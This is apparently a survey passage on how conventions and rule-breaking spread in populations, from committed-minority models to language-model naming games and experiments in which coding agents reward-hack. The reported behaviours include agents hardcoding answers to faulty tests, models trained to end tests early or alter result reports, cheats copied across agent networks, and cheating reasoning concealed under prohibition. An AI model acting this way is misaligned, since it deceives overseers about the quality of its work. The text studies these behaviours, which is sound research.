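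There is still a minimum number of influencers. On a four-neighbour grid whose edges wrap around, two influencers can never convert anyone, because an agent next to both sees at most a tie. Two influencers make up 2% of a population of 100 but only 0.0002% of a population of a million.

Because influencers often succeeded if given enough time, the researchers fitted an equation for the number of steps until full adoption, using more than 350,000 runs on networks of 225 agents. Doubling the share of influencers cuts this time to about a third, while extending agents' memory from 10 steps to 100 increases it by about 70%. A little movement shortens it considerably, but more movement has little further effect. More neighbours usually speed up adoption, except when influencers are few and memories are long.

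In Shymanski and colleagues' comparison of models, the number of influencers alone explains 78% of the variation in time to full adoption. Adding memory raises the figure to 83%, adding mobility raises it to 85%, and adding the number of neighbours raises it to 91%. These results suggest that the number of influencers affects speed most, although Shymanski and colleagues call mobility the dominant accelerator. Mobility may matter more than the percentages suggest, because runs that never reach full adoption have no completion time. Mobility's effect on the threshold is much clearer.

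### If the minority gives up

The near-inevitability depends on influencers never losing motivation. Shymanski and colleagues leave influencers that do lose it to future work, but the model's rules suggest that the two conventions would coexist if influencers on a grid converted a square block of agents, then gave up and followed the same rule as everyone else. The block would neither shrink nor grow, like the stalled block of B players on the earlier grid.

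In a population that mixes at random, the minority must stay committed until enough of the others have switched. Learners that rarely explore can take a long time to switch. In the earlier example, an agent needed up to about 200 rounds even though half its partners played B. If the committed agents gave up before then, the others would still be playing A. Once the others have switched, B can persist without the committed minority, just as the false forecast survived among language model agents after its permanent believers had become ordinary agents.

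People who start a change often end up worse off. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiments, most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout, even in groups that switched. Centola and colleagues' confederates were told to persist, so we can't tell from their success how many volunteers would have persisted as long. A software agent with a fixed action can persist despite losses until someone removes or retrains it. Whether it also reaches new neighbours, as the influencers do, depends on how its operators assign its partners.

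## Conventions among language model agents

How large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention depends on the rule the other agents use to choose. In most of the models so far, researchers wrote that rule themselves. With language model agents, they have to discover it by experiment, because nobody programmed these agents to follow a majority or to abandon a name after a failure.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli did this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* with four models: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from Meta, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each population consisted of copies of one model, usually 24, and the agents chose names from ten letters of the alphabet. Paired agents each gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't.

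Whenever an agent had to choose, the model received a prompt describing a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2. The model had to pick a letter for Player 1 from a randomly ordered list. The prompt also included a record of the agent's last five meetings, with both players' choices, the payoffs and the agent's score. It contained no mention of a population, although "Player 2" was a randomly drawn agent each time.

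Each agent's record holds only its own meetings, so this is own-experience learning. It happens in context, without changing the model's weights. Unlike the value learners described earlier, the agents also see what each partner chose.

### Time to agreement

Two agents choosing at random among ten letters would match in one meeting in ten, but populations of three of the models had settled on a single letter by round 15. Llama-2, the oldest model, took longer. If each round has as many meetings as there are agents, as in the group's later work, each agent had taken part in about 30 meetings by round 15. Several letters were about equally common at first, and then one quickly displaced the rest, much as in the original Naming Game.

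Llama-3 populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, in a similar number of rounds. So did populations that could choose from all 26 letters.

### A bias that no agent starts with

Any of the ten letters would have served equally well, but populations settled on some much more often than others. Individual agents' preferences can sometimes explain this. When all 26 letters were available, agents overwhelmingly chose A on their first move, and their populations agreed on A. The order of the letters can't explain the difference, because it was random in every prompt.

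To test whether a population can favour a name that its members individually don't, the researchers limited the choice to two names, Q and M. They recorded the first choices of agents with empty histories, 5,000 for Llama-3 and 10,000 for each of the other models. Then they ran 40 populations per model.

| Model | First choices that were M | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
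| Llama-3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama-2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%. Llama-3 agents chose Q first slightly more often, but their populations always settled on M, so they didn't simply magnify a small initial preference. The evidence for Claude is weaker, because a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur about 8% of the time if both letters were equally likely to win. The effect also depends on the names. When the options were F and J, Llama-3 populations settled on F in 24 of 40 runs, which could easily have arisen by chance.

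The researchers traced the bias in Llama-3.1 by examining what an agent does after each possible history. In its first meeting, an agent chooses the two letters about equally often. In its second, it almost always repeats its letter if the first meeting succeeded (99.4%) and switches if it failed (97.3%). It does this nearly equally for both letters, so M's overall share stays close to half, at 48.7%.

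The difference appears in the third meeting, when agents may have mixed records:

| First two meetings | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|
| Failed with Q, then failed with M | 55% |
| Failed with M, then failed with Q | 85% |
| Matched on Q, then failed with Q | 94% |
| Matched on M, then failed with M | 16% |

The first two percentages add up to 140 and the last two to 110, whereas both sums would be 100 if agents treated the letters alike. An agent that has failed with both letters tends to choose M whichever it tried first, and an agent that has had one success is less likely to give up M than Q. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, M's share rises to 56.3%. Agents then encounter M more often and have more successes with it, so its lead grows, as it did in the model of Brooks and colleagues.

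Testing agents in isolation would miss this bias, because it shows only in how agents respond to mixed histories. Nobody has explained why Llama-3.1 responds to them unevenly. The bias doesn't depend on fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. In a version of the model without fine-tuning, two random character strings started almost even, and one reached 63% by the second meeting.

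### Critical mass in each model

For the committed-minority tests, the researchers filled every agent's history with successful meetings on one letter, then committed some agents to the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | Population | To replace M | To replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
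| Llama-3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama-2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama-3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, while Llama-2 populations kept M until two-thirds of the agents were committed to Q. Only Claude populations needed a committed share close to the 25% found among people.

A simplified calculation shows how such large differences can arise. Suppose an agent that fails with M gives it up with probability m, and an agent that fails with Q gives it up with probability q, whatever happened before. When an ordinary M player meets an ordinary Q player, both fail, so M loses a player with probability m and gains one with probability q. If m and q are equal, these changes cancel out on average. Only meetings with committed agents then change the expected number of M players, so a committed minority of any size eventually wins.

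If q is larger than m, a population that follows Q has no defence, because M gains from every such meeting. A population that follows M gives way completely only if the share committed to Q exceeds

1 − m/q

In the third meeting, Llama-3.1 agents that had succeeded once and then failed gave up Q 93.6% of the time and M 84.1% of the time. These values give a critical mass of 0% for replacing Q and 10% for replacing M. The measured 42% is higher, presumably because an agent with several successes on M is less likely to switch than an agent with one. The researchers similarly explain that agents that follow M soon have histories that make them less likely to change, while agents that follow Q keep trying the alternative.

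The models' figures are not strictly comparable. Llama-3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five, and the researchers ran each Llama-3 test three times, compared with ten for the other models. Populations of the other models had to convert within 30 rounds, so a high figure for one of them may partly reflect slow learning.

### Do the models already know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected to the claim that these conventions emerge spontaneously. They pointed out that the simulation code makes agents keep the last name they matched on, which makes further matches on that name more likely. Their main objection was that the models' training data probably included text about coordination games, which the models may simply be reproducing.

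To test whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg showed its rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but fewer predicted how the game would converge. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that an observer can't tell agents that develop a convention from agents that act out a familiar result. They thought that disguising the game with unusual symbols wouldn't help much, and that researchers would need either a game no model has encountered before or control over the training data.

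In their abstract, they go further and say that data leakage explains the results better. The questions don't establish this, because they prompt a model to name a theory, and a model that can do so when asked may not use that knowledge when it plays.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) also asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. Every answer was one player. If the agents had followed the models' advice to stick to their first successful name, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would never have agreed. The reply also argues that if the agents had been following a script towards a fixed outcome, they would have ignored the committed minorities, and Llama-3.1 populations would not have left an established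 convention by themselves.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Since the weights don't change during the game, how an agent responds to successes and failures must come from its training and the prompt. Barrie and Törnberg are therefore right that the experiments can't show that models invent coordination or that they coordinate for the same reasons as people. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) similarly concludes that researchers already knew payoffs for matching produce conventions, and that the study wasn't designed to show where a model's norms come from.

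But knowing about coordination games gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q, and it doesn't explain why agents running one model switch conventions when faced with a single committed agent, while those running another keep theirs against fifteen. The committed-minority tests are also good evidence of transmission, because the researchers changed only what some agents said, and the others changed their choices after meeting them. These tests rule out a fixed script. They don't rule out a general strategy learned in training, such as copying recent partners, which would also let a minority win.

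The reply defends the rule about keeping matched names as a standard part of the Naming Game but leaves open whether agreement depends on it, and later work suggests that it doesn't. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), agents received a plain record of their last five meetings, including both successes and failures, and nearly all populations still agreed. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) also removed the payoffs. Its GPT-4o agents only heard the names that others used, and they still converged on one name.

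### From chance to certainty as populations grow

Tanaka also found that population size affects how predictable the choice is. When agents could call something "Dog" or "Cat", groups of 8 settled on different names in different runs, but groups of 800 always settled on "Cat". An arbitrary early choice can spread through a small group because it makes up a noticeable part of what everyone hears. In a large group, such choices mostly cancel out, while a slight preference for one name pushes every meeting in the same direction.

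Flint and colleagues measured this for four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". Querying a model for every choice would be too slow in a large population, but with two words and five remembered meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 histories. The researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word after every history, then simulated agents that looked up these probabilities in a table. Runs that queried the models directly gave closely matching results.

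Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The winning word wasn't always the one that individual agents preferred. Llama-3.1 agents with empty histories preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". A test with a few agents can therefore give a wrong idea of what a few thousand will do.

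Large populations of Llama-3.1 agents never agreed on one word from two of the pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more", although they lost points for every mismatch. Agreement on either word was unstable because any small departure from it tended to grow, or at least didn't die out, so the populations kept using both words.

### Networks and well-connected agents

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 1,000 to 100,000 agents on networks, using the same lookup tables. The next table gives the median critical mass among 10,000 agents, with committed agents in random positions. The strong word is the one a fully mixed population prefers.

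| Model | Mixed: replace strong word | Mixed: replace weak word | Four contacts: replace strong word | Four contacts: replace weak word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 24% | 0.2% | 31% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 10% | 12% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 23% | 42% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 26% | 13% | 10% |

The medians exclude cases in which a population abandoned its word without any committed agents. The wide differences between models and between words therefore persist in populations hundreds of times larger than the original ones.

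For GPT-4o and Phi-4, a sparse network roughly halves the critical mass in most cases, possibly because each agent's contacts are fixed. If 10% of agents are committed, about 5% of the positions in a four-contact network have two or more committed neighbours. An ordinary agent in one of these positions keeps hearing the new word in at least half its meetings, while every agent in a mixed population hears it in only about a tenth of meetings over time. Llama-3.1 shows the opposite pattern for the strong word, so sparse contacts don't always make a convention easier to replace.

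The position of the committed agents matters even more. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random ones and 35% when they held the least connected. An attacker could therefore change a convention by placing a few committed agents in well-connected positions, without deceiving or breaking into any other agent.

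Sparse networks also slowed agreement, by up to twelve times, but they ended one of the stalls. Llama-3.1 agents agreed on "old" or "young" when each had four fixed contacts. The stall returned when the researchers reshuffled all the links before every meeting, so agreement depended on meeting the same neighbours repeatedly. In two cases with GPT-4o, the network changed which word won. Well-mixed populations of 10,000 always chose "she" over "he", while 95% of those with four contacts per agent chose "he".

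These simulations use tables from models that were already old by late 2026, and the agents only choose between two words. The results show what can happen in a population of language models, but the percentages may not apply to newer models or other behaviours.

### Populations of different models

Companies often combine a strong model with cheaper ones. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed large, medium and small models from the same family, eight agents of each, in a game without payoffs. They tested seven families, including GPT-5 and Claude 5. Each agent remembered the last 20 labels it had heard, and its memory started with only its own model's label, a meaningless five-letter string.

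In every family, the strongest model's label won most often. With two models and two labels, the stronger model's label won between 67% and 83% of runs in the four families tested. When three models of similar size came from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, close to an equal chance for each.

The strong models didn't behave like committed agents, since they also took up other labels for a while. Minegishi and colleagues describe the process with the replicator equation, in which each label grows faster the more common it already is. They estimated a strength for each model from the runs. For Google's Gemma 4 family it was 3.44 for the largest model and 2.52 for the smallest. If only those two labels are in use, the larger model's label grows once its share exceeds

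2.52/(3.44 + 2.52)

or about 42%. The strengths act like the payoffs in the earlier coordination game, where the tipping point was 2/(2 + 3), even though here nobody earns anything. From an even start, the larger model's label is already past the tipping point, and chance decides the runs it loses.

Minegishi and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context. Such a model produces the most common label in its memory more often than the label appears there, so a few different labels hardly change its output. This explanation is a conjecture, but the results are consistent across seven model families. They imply that if a strong model has an undesired behaviour, weaker models around it may be more likely to adopt the behaviour than to correct it.

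Longer memories slowed agreement, as they did among reinforcement learners. Larger populations needed more meetings in total, but each agent spoke only about twice as often in a group of 24 as in a group of three.

### When agents see what everyone thinks

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied the opposite kind of learning. Their agents had no memory, but before each choice they saw the current opinion of every other agent. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, ranging from immigration policy to cats and dogs. Let m be the lead of the first opinion, from −1 when everyone holds the second to 1 when everyone holds the first. An agent then chooses the first opinion with a probability of about

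½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β expresses how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h is its own preference. If β is above 1 and the preference is weak enough, either opinion can persist once most agents hold it. At β = 2, for example, this is possible even if an agent would choose the first opinion up to 74% of the time when the others are evenly divided. A population of such agents can stay with the second opinion for a very long time.

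More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition with the model Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. In one test on Gemma, the researchers added 35 committed agents to 50 ordinary ones and later removed them. The ordinary agents kept the new opinion, just as Banerjee and Moghaddas's agents kept the false forecast. On energy policy, even 225 committed agents changed the population's opinion only while they were present, because the models' preference for renewable energy was too strong.

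De Marzo and colleagues call a population misaligned when it holds an opinion it would not have reached from an even start. This departure from the model's own tendency isn't necessarily harmful, and is plainly harmless when the opinion is about cats and dogs. The result matters for undesired behaviour because a model that avoids a behaviour when tested alone may still persist in it among others that show it.

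De Marzo, Castellano and García found that groups of agents that see everyone stop reaching agreement above a certain size. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) later traced this limit to perception. The agents recognise a three-to-one majority in a list of any length, but they miss a narrow lead in a long list. Agents that learn from their own experience don't have this difficulty, because a record of five meetings is the same length however large the population is.

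De Marzo and colleagues also found that more capable models follow the majority more closely when choosing between two names, and they expect the problem to grow. This may hold only when there is no correct answer, since capable models may resist a majority when they can work out that it is wrong. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested models against a unanimous majority that gave a wrong answer. When the models reasoned before answering, larger ones conformed less, with a correlation of −0.78 between size and conformity. All models conformed more on harder tasks.

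## Copying a teammate's cheat

Cheating on a test breaks a rule, unlike using the names that language model agents agreed on. Like the empty answer file, cheating can benefit an agent whatever other agents do, so it can spread from one agent to another only if agents see each other's work or messages.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested how far this goes, each with its design and analysis fixed beforehand. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. About 80% ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and the results below are for that model unless stated otherwise.

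The programming problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark built by changing the tests of existing problems so that they contradict the instructions. In Vaid's main version, one expected answer is wrong. If the correct result for some input is 2, the test may accept only 3, so correct code always fails. Agents could read and run the tests, but the instructions forbade altering them or writing special cases for particular inputs. Agents that couldn't complete the task were to write ABORT and explain why. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent might write code that returned 3 for that one input.

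### One sentence about acceptance

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds and let them open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program marked each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct work. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated even though the record was still empty.

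The increase came from the instructions, which told teams, but not agents working alone, that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record and didn't receive the sentence, 4 of 68 did. Zhong and colleagues had already found that wording can affect cheating this much. On a version of the problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% when told to stop and point out flawed tests.

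Even at the lone agents' rate of 7%, a team of 16 whose members cheated independently would have a 69% chance of containing at least one cheater in the first round.

### One accepted cheat is enough

Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This difference probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because in live teams a problem that tempts one agent to cheat may also tempt its teammates, whether or not they see what it did. The 4% is also far below the 33% who cheated with an empty record, which suggests that either the teams with only honest work had less tempting problems or honest examples discouraged cheating.

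Vaid avoided the first difficulty by planting the records, so that only the number of accepted cheats varied. The last column below shows how many agents would cheat after three examples if each example independently had the same chance of converting an agent as the first.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats | Three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | over 99% |
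| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | over 99% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

For gpt-5.6-luna, seeing one cheat raised the cheating rate by 52 percentage points instead of 90, presumably because the acceptance sentence had already led many agents to cheat without seeing an example.

These results look like simple contagion, because the first example had most of the effect. With gpt-5.6-terra, it converted about half of the agents that would otherwise have stayed honest. The results show no sign of reinforcement either. The chance of adoption per exposure, the measure that Wan and colleagues use, fell from 49% for the first cheat to about 13% for each of the next two. A second copy may add little because the first already shows that the cheat works and that the system accepts it. Or some problems may make cheating harder or less tempting, so that the agents still honest after one example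 are the hardest to convert. That could hide a little reinforcement, but the cheat still wouldn't need several examples to spread.

In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code instead of pasting in a teammate's, so the agents were copying only the approach.

### Its own attempt or a teammate's

One experiment comes close to directly comparing learning from one's own experience with learning by observation. Vaid showed agents the same accepted cheat, either as a teammate's submission or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 (86%) repeated it when it was presented as their own.

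The agents hadn't actually made the earlier attempt, so the experiment tests how they respond to a record of success rather than how they learn by trial and error. But both kinds of record were very persuasive. The two kinds of learning differ more in how often an agent gets such a record. About 93% of agents working alone never produced a cheat they could later repeat, while in a team, everyone who opens the file sees one agent's success.

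The cheat's actual author affected copying more than the author it was credited to. In other conditions of the same experiment, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. This might help explain why, in the first experiment, a working cheat raised cheating among lone agents only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and crediting it to an accepted teammate made no difference. If the experimenters wrote that cheat too, agents may have found it less natural to imitate. Studies that use examples written by experimenters could therefore underestimate copying.

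### Networks of 256 agents

To see whether cheating would spread beyond a small team, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents always submitted correct code. The remaining 191 chose freely after seeing their neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

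Most of the early cheats must have had a source other than the planted cheater, because 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated and at most six agents in each network could see its code. A follow-up experiment suggests that agents cheated because they saw honest agents fail. When agents could see six failing teammates, none of whom had cheated, 14% cheated. In teams of the same size with an empty record, none of 155 agents did. Team size wasn't responsible, since only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 with an empty record.

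Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is stronger evidence of copying than the rise to 30%, because cheating could also have risen that far without copying. If 11% of the agents that were still honest had discovered the cheat in each round and then kept using it, 37% would have been cheating by the fourth round.

Even that gap may overstate the influence of a cheating neighbour. Most cheats in the first round came from agents without a cheating neighbour, so a figure as low as 2% probably also includes networks where cheating was rare for other reasons. For example, honest agents posted warnings in some networks, and agents in others worked on a second problem, on which all 3,055 submissions followed the rule.

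The result for the second problem is little evidence about whether a habit of cheating lasts. Each agent worked on only one problem, and the number of submissions matches four separate networks over four rounds, so these agents had apparently never worked on the first problem. The result does show that the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. With the same model, the same kind of network and a planted cheater, there was widespread cheating on one problem and none on the other. Two problems are too few to tell which outcome is typical.

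Cheating reached 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in clustered ones. The experiment was too small to establish a difference, but the direction fits simple contagion better than the prediction that clustering helps spread behaviours that agents adopt only after seeing several examples. The order in which agents adopted the cheat can't show which mechanism was at work. Cencetti, Contreras and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks*, identify the mechanism partly from whether well-connected agents adopt early, but every agent in this experiment had the same number of neighbours.

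### What carries over to a new problem

Two other experiments do test persistence. In the first, agents solved one problem and then received a second, with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty.

The record was empty, but the conversation still contained the first problem, so an agent that had copied the cheat could also see that its own version had passed. The carry-over may therefore combine both kinds of learning, with agents copying the cheat from a teammate and then repeating it because it had worked for them.

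In the second experiment, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. The rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could easily be chance with 168 agents in each group. Most of the habit disappeared when the conversation was dropped, as in-context changes do. Starting each task with a fresh agent would therefore remove much of the carry-over, but it wouldn't help if the accepted cheat stayed in a file that the fresh agent also reads.

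### When the system rejects the cheat

Vaid tested whether rejecting cheats discourages copying by showing agents identical code with different labels. The odds of copying were about 22 times as high when the cheat was labelled accepted as when it was labelled rejected, labelled as accepted but later reversed, or left unlabelled. But most agents still copied a cheat labelled rejected. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

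Automatic labels show only whether code passes the tests. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat with the reviewer's label, 59 (34%) cheated, about five times the rate for agents working alone. The rejected cheats had stayed in the record, where other agents could see them. None of the 17 experiments tested whether deleting them would stop the spread, but Vaid proposes doing so.

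Explaining the record reduced copying more in some models than in others. Adding a note that the test was faulty roughly halved copying in gpt-4.1 (from 86% to 44%) and gpt-5.6-terra (from 61% to 32%), but reduced it only from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna. Telling gpt-4.1 that the record only described what teammates had done left copying at 80%.

### Warnings from honest agents

Other agents can supply the missing explanation. When a record contained an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. When an honest teammate also sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, only 18 did. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat had no effect (53 of 84), perhaps because agents had already seen the case for it in the code.

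Two warnings worked better than one. With one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. Repetition may therefore promote honesty more visibly than it promotes cheating, although the first warning had a larger effect than the second.

After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when it was labelled as accepted in the record. When an honest agent's note explaining why it had aborted the task appeared beside an accepted cheat, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note. Vaid therefore recommends warning teams before the system accepts any work, and requiring code to pass hidden tests before it is labelled as accepted.

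In the large networks, warnings from the planted honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% where those agents were silent. Silent examples didn't prevent the spread, even though the honest agents made up a quarter of each network, about the share that overturned a naming convention among people. But people were rewarded for matching that minority, whereas agents that matched the honest ones failed the test. Seeing the honest agents' correct code fail may even have encouraged cheating.

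### Permission or method

A teammate's accepted cheat gives an agent two things it didn't have before. The label suggests that the system tolerates cheating, and the code shows how to do it. Four results from different experiments allow a rough separation of the two:

| | No cheat in view | Teammate's cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Acceptance stated | 30 of 68 (44%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

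Telling agents that passing code is accepted multiplies their odds of cheating by about 13 when they have no cheat to copy and by 15 when they have one. Showing them a cheat multiplies the odds by about 29 if they haven't been told that passing code is accepted and by 34 if they have. On the odds scale, the example has the larger effect, and the two effects are nearly independent. The comparison is approximate because one of the four groups worked alone, while the others saw a team record.

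Vaid puts more weight on permission. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning as grounds for copying, though such reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour. The label experiments are better evidence because they kept the code identical and changed only its description in the record. Another measurement, from inside the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, used a scale where 0 corresponds to working alone and 1 to being told that cheating is allowed. An accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

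The comparison does not fully separate the effect of seeing a method from the effect of a social signal. An unlabelled cheat shows an agent a method, but it also shows that a teammate was willing to break the rule. An agent also learns from the acceptance sentence what will earn a pass, so it may be pursuing the stated goal without concluding that anyone has given it permission.

A cleaner test of permission would use a violation that takes no skill. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) came close to this in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, where 12 language models acted as purchasing assistants under an environmental rule that required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. A model could break the rule just by choosing a cheaper supplier, so another agent's example had no technique to teach. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in only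 two models, by 41 and 28 percentage points. News that a peer company had been fined had a stronger effect in some models, raising compliance in one from 8% to 92%.

Seeing what happens to others can thus change an agent's behaviour even when it teaches the agent nothing about how to break the rule. But in most of these models, seeing a violation go unpunished did not have a clear effect, so the permission implied by a peer's example is unlikely to explain copying rates above 90% unless the example also shows how to cheat. Explicit permission had a stronger effect. When a manager authorised the assistants to use any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and penalty.

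### Other models and other tasks

The choice of model can affect copying more than anything in the record. All the OpenAI models that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, as did two small open models, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat, so it had evidently noticed the flaw and declined to use it. These results don't establish a ranking of developers, because Opus 5.5 was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that an earlier Claude model copied far more often than GPT-5.5. Okamoto and colleagues also found large differences between models, with overall compliance ranging from 43.5% to 89.5%. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training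 predicted a model's compliance.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Agents working alone seldom cheat on short problems like these, so a teammate's example could raise the rate a lot. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of such problems but on 76% of comparable tasks in larger software projects. Copying could add much less where most agents would find and use the flaw anyway.

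An engineer's informal check points to another limit. Mawer (2026, *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*) ran Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code 200 times on a small software project with contradictory tests for a tax calculation. In some versions, the project already contained a special case written to satisfy a test, with a comment saying that a reviewer had approved it. None of the runs added another special case. Mawer attributes the contrast with the team experiments to what each system accepts, but the choice of model could explain it equally well, since the runs used two smaller Claude models and Claude Opus 5.5 hadn't cheated in the team experiments either.

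No agent removed the old special case in any of the 80 runs that started with it in the code. An agent that resists a cheat may still leave it there, where a more susceptible agent can find it later.

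## When a copied cheat grows or dies out

A cheat that stays in shared code can reach a second agent, whose own version can then reach a third. In Vaid's networks, the planted cheater kept cheating until the end, so other agents could always copy it. Hu and colleagues followed cheats through chains of six agents after the original cheater had left, and worked out when a cheat becomes more common along the chain and when it disappears.

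### Sources that learned from their rewards

The first cheaters in these experiments learned to cheat from their own rewards. Hu and colleagues trained small open models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on about 49,000 invented documents about programming tests. The documents mentioned ways to pass a test without solving the problem and described them as misaligned. After ordinary instruction training, the models practised on hard competition problems, and most of their reward depended on an automated evaluator with known flaws. Qwen and Gemma both learned to exploit the flaws. Gemma usually ended the test before it checked any answers, and Qwen mainly changed how the results were reported.

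The documents and the rewards were both necessary. When a source had been trained with only one of them, at most about 2% of the submissions by agents that saw its work were cheats, and in most combinations none were.

In a separate set-up, the prompt described the tricks directly. Telling the models not to use them delayed cheating but did not prevent it, and made it harder to see. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B openly described the trick in its written reasoning for 98% of its cheats when the prompt encouraged cheating, but for fewer than 1% when the prompt forbade it.

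### How often other models copied

The agents that received the sources' work had no such training. Their prompt described a team with a library of solutions that had passed the automated tests, and included three, five or ten of those solutions. All the examples were for other problems, so to cheat, an agent had to recognise the trick and adapt it. The prompt didn't mention cheating. Vaid's agents had instructions that forbade it, but they usually saw a cheat for the problem they were working on.

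Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a cheat only if it passed the flawed evaluator, failed a stricter one and contained one of three known tricks. They inspected 400 of these submissions by hand and agreed with the label every time.

The table shows copying from one of the most influential sources, a Gemini 3.1 Pro agent that had picked up the cheat at the sixth step of a chain. Each agent saw ten of the source's solutions. The last column gives the share of problems on which the agent cheated at least once, counting only problems where its first attempt failed. After that failure, the agent saw the test results and could try again for up to eight rounds.

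| Model | Cheated on first attempt | Cheated after a failed first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 87% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | under 1% | under 1% |

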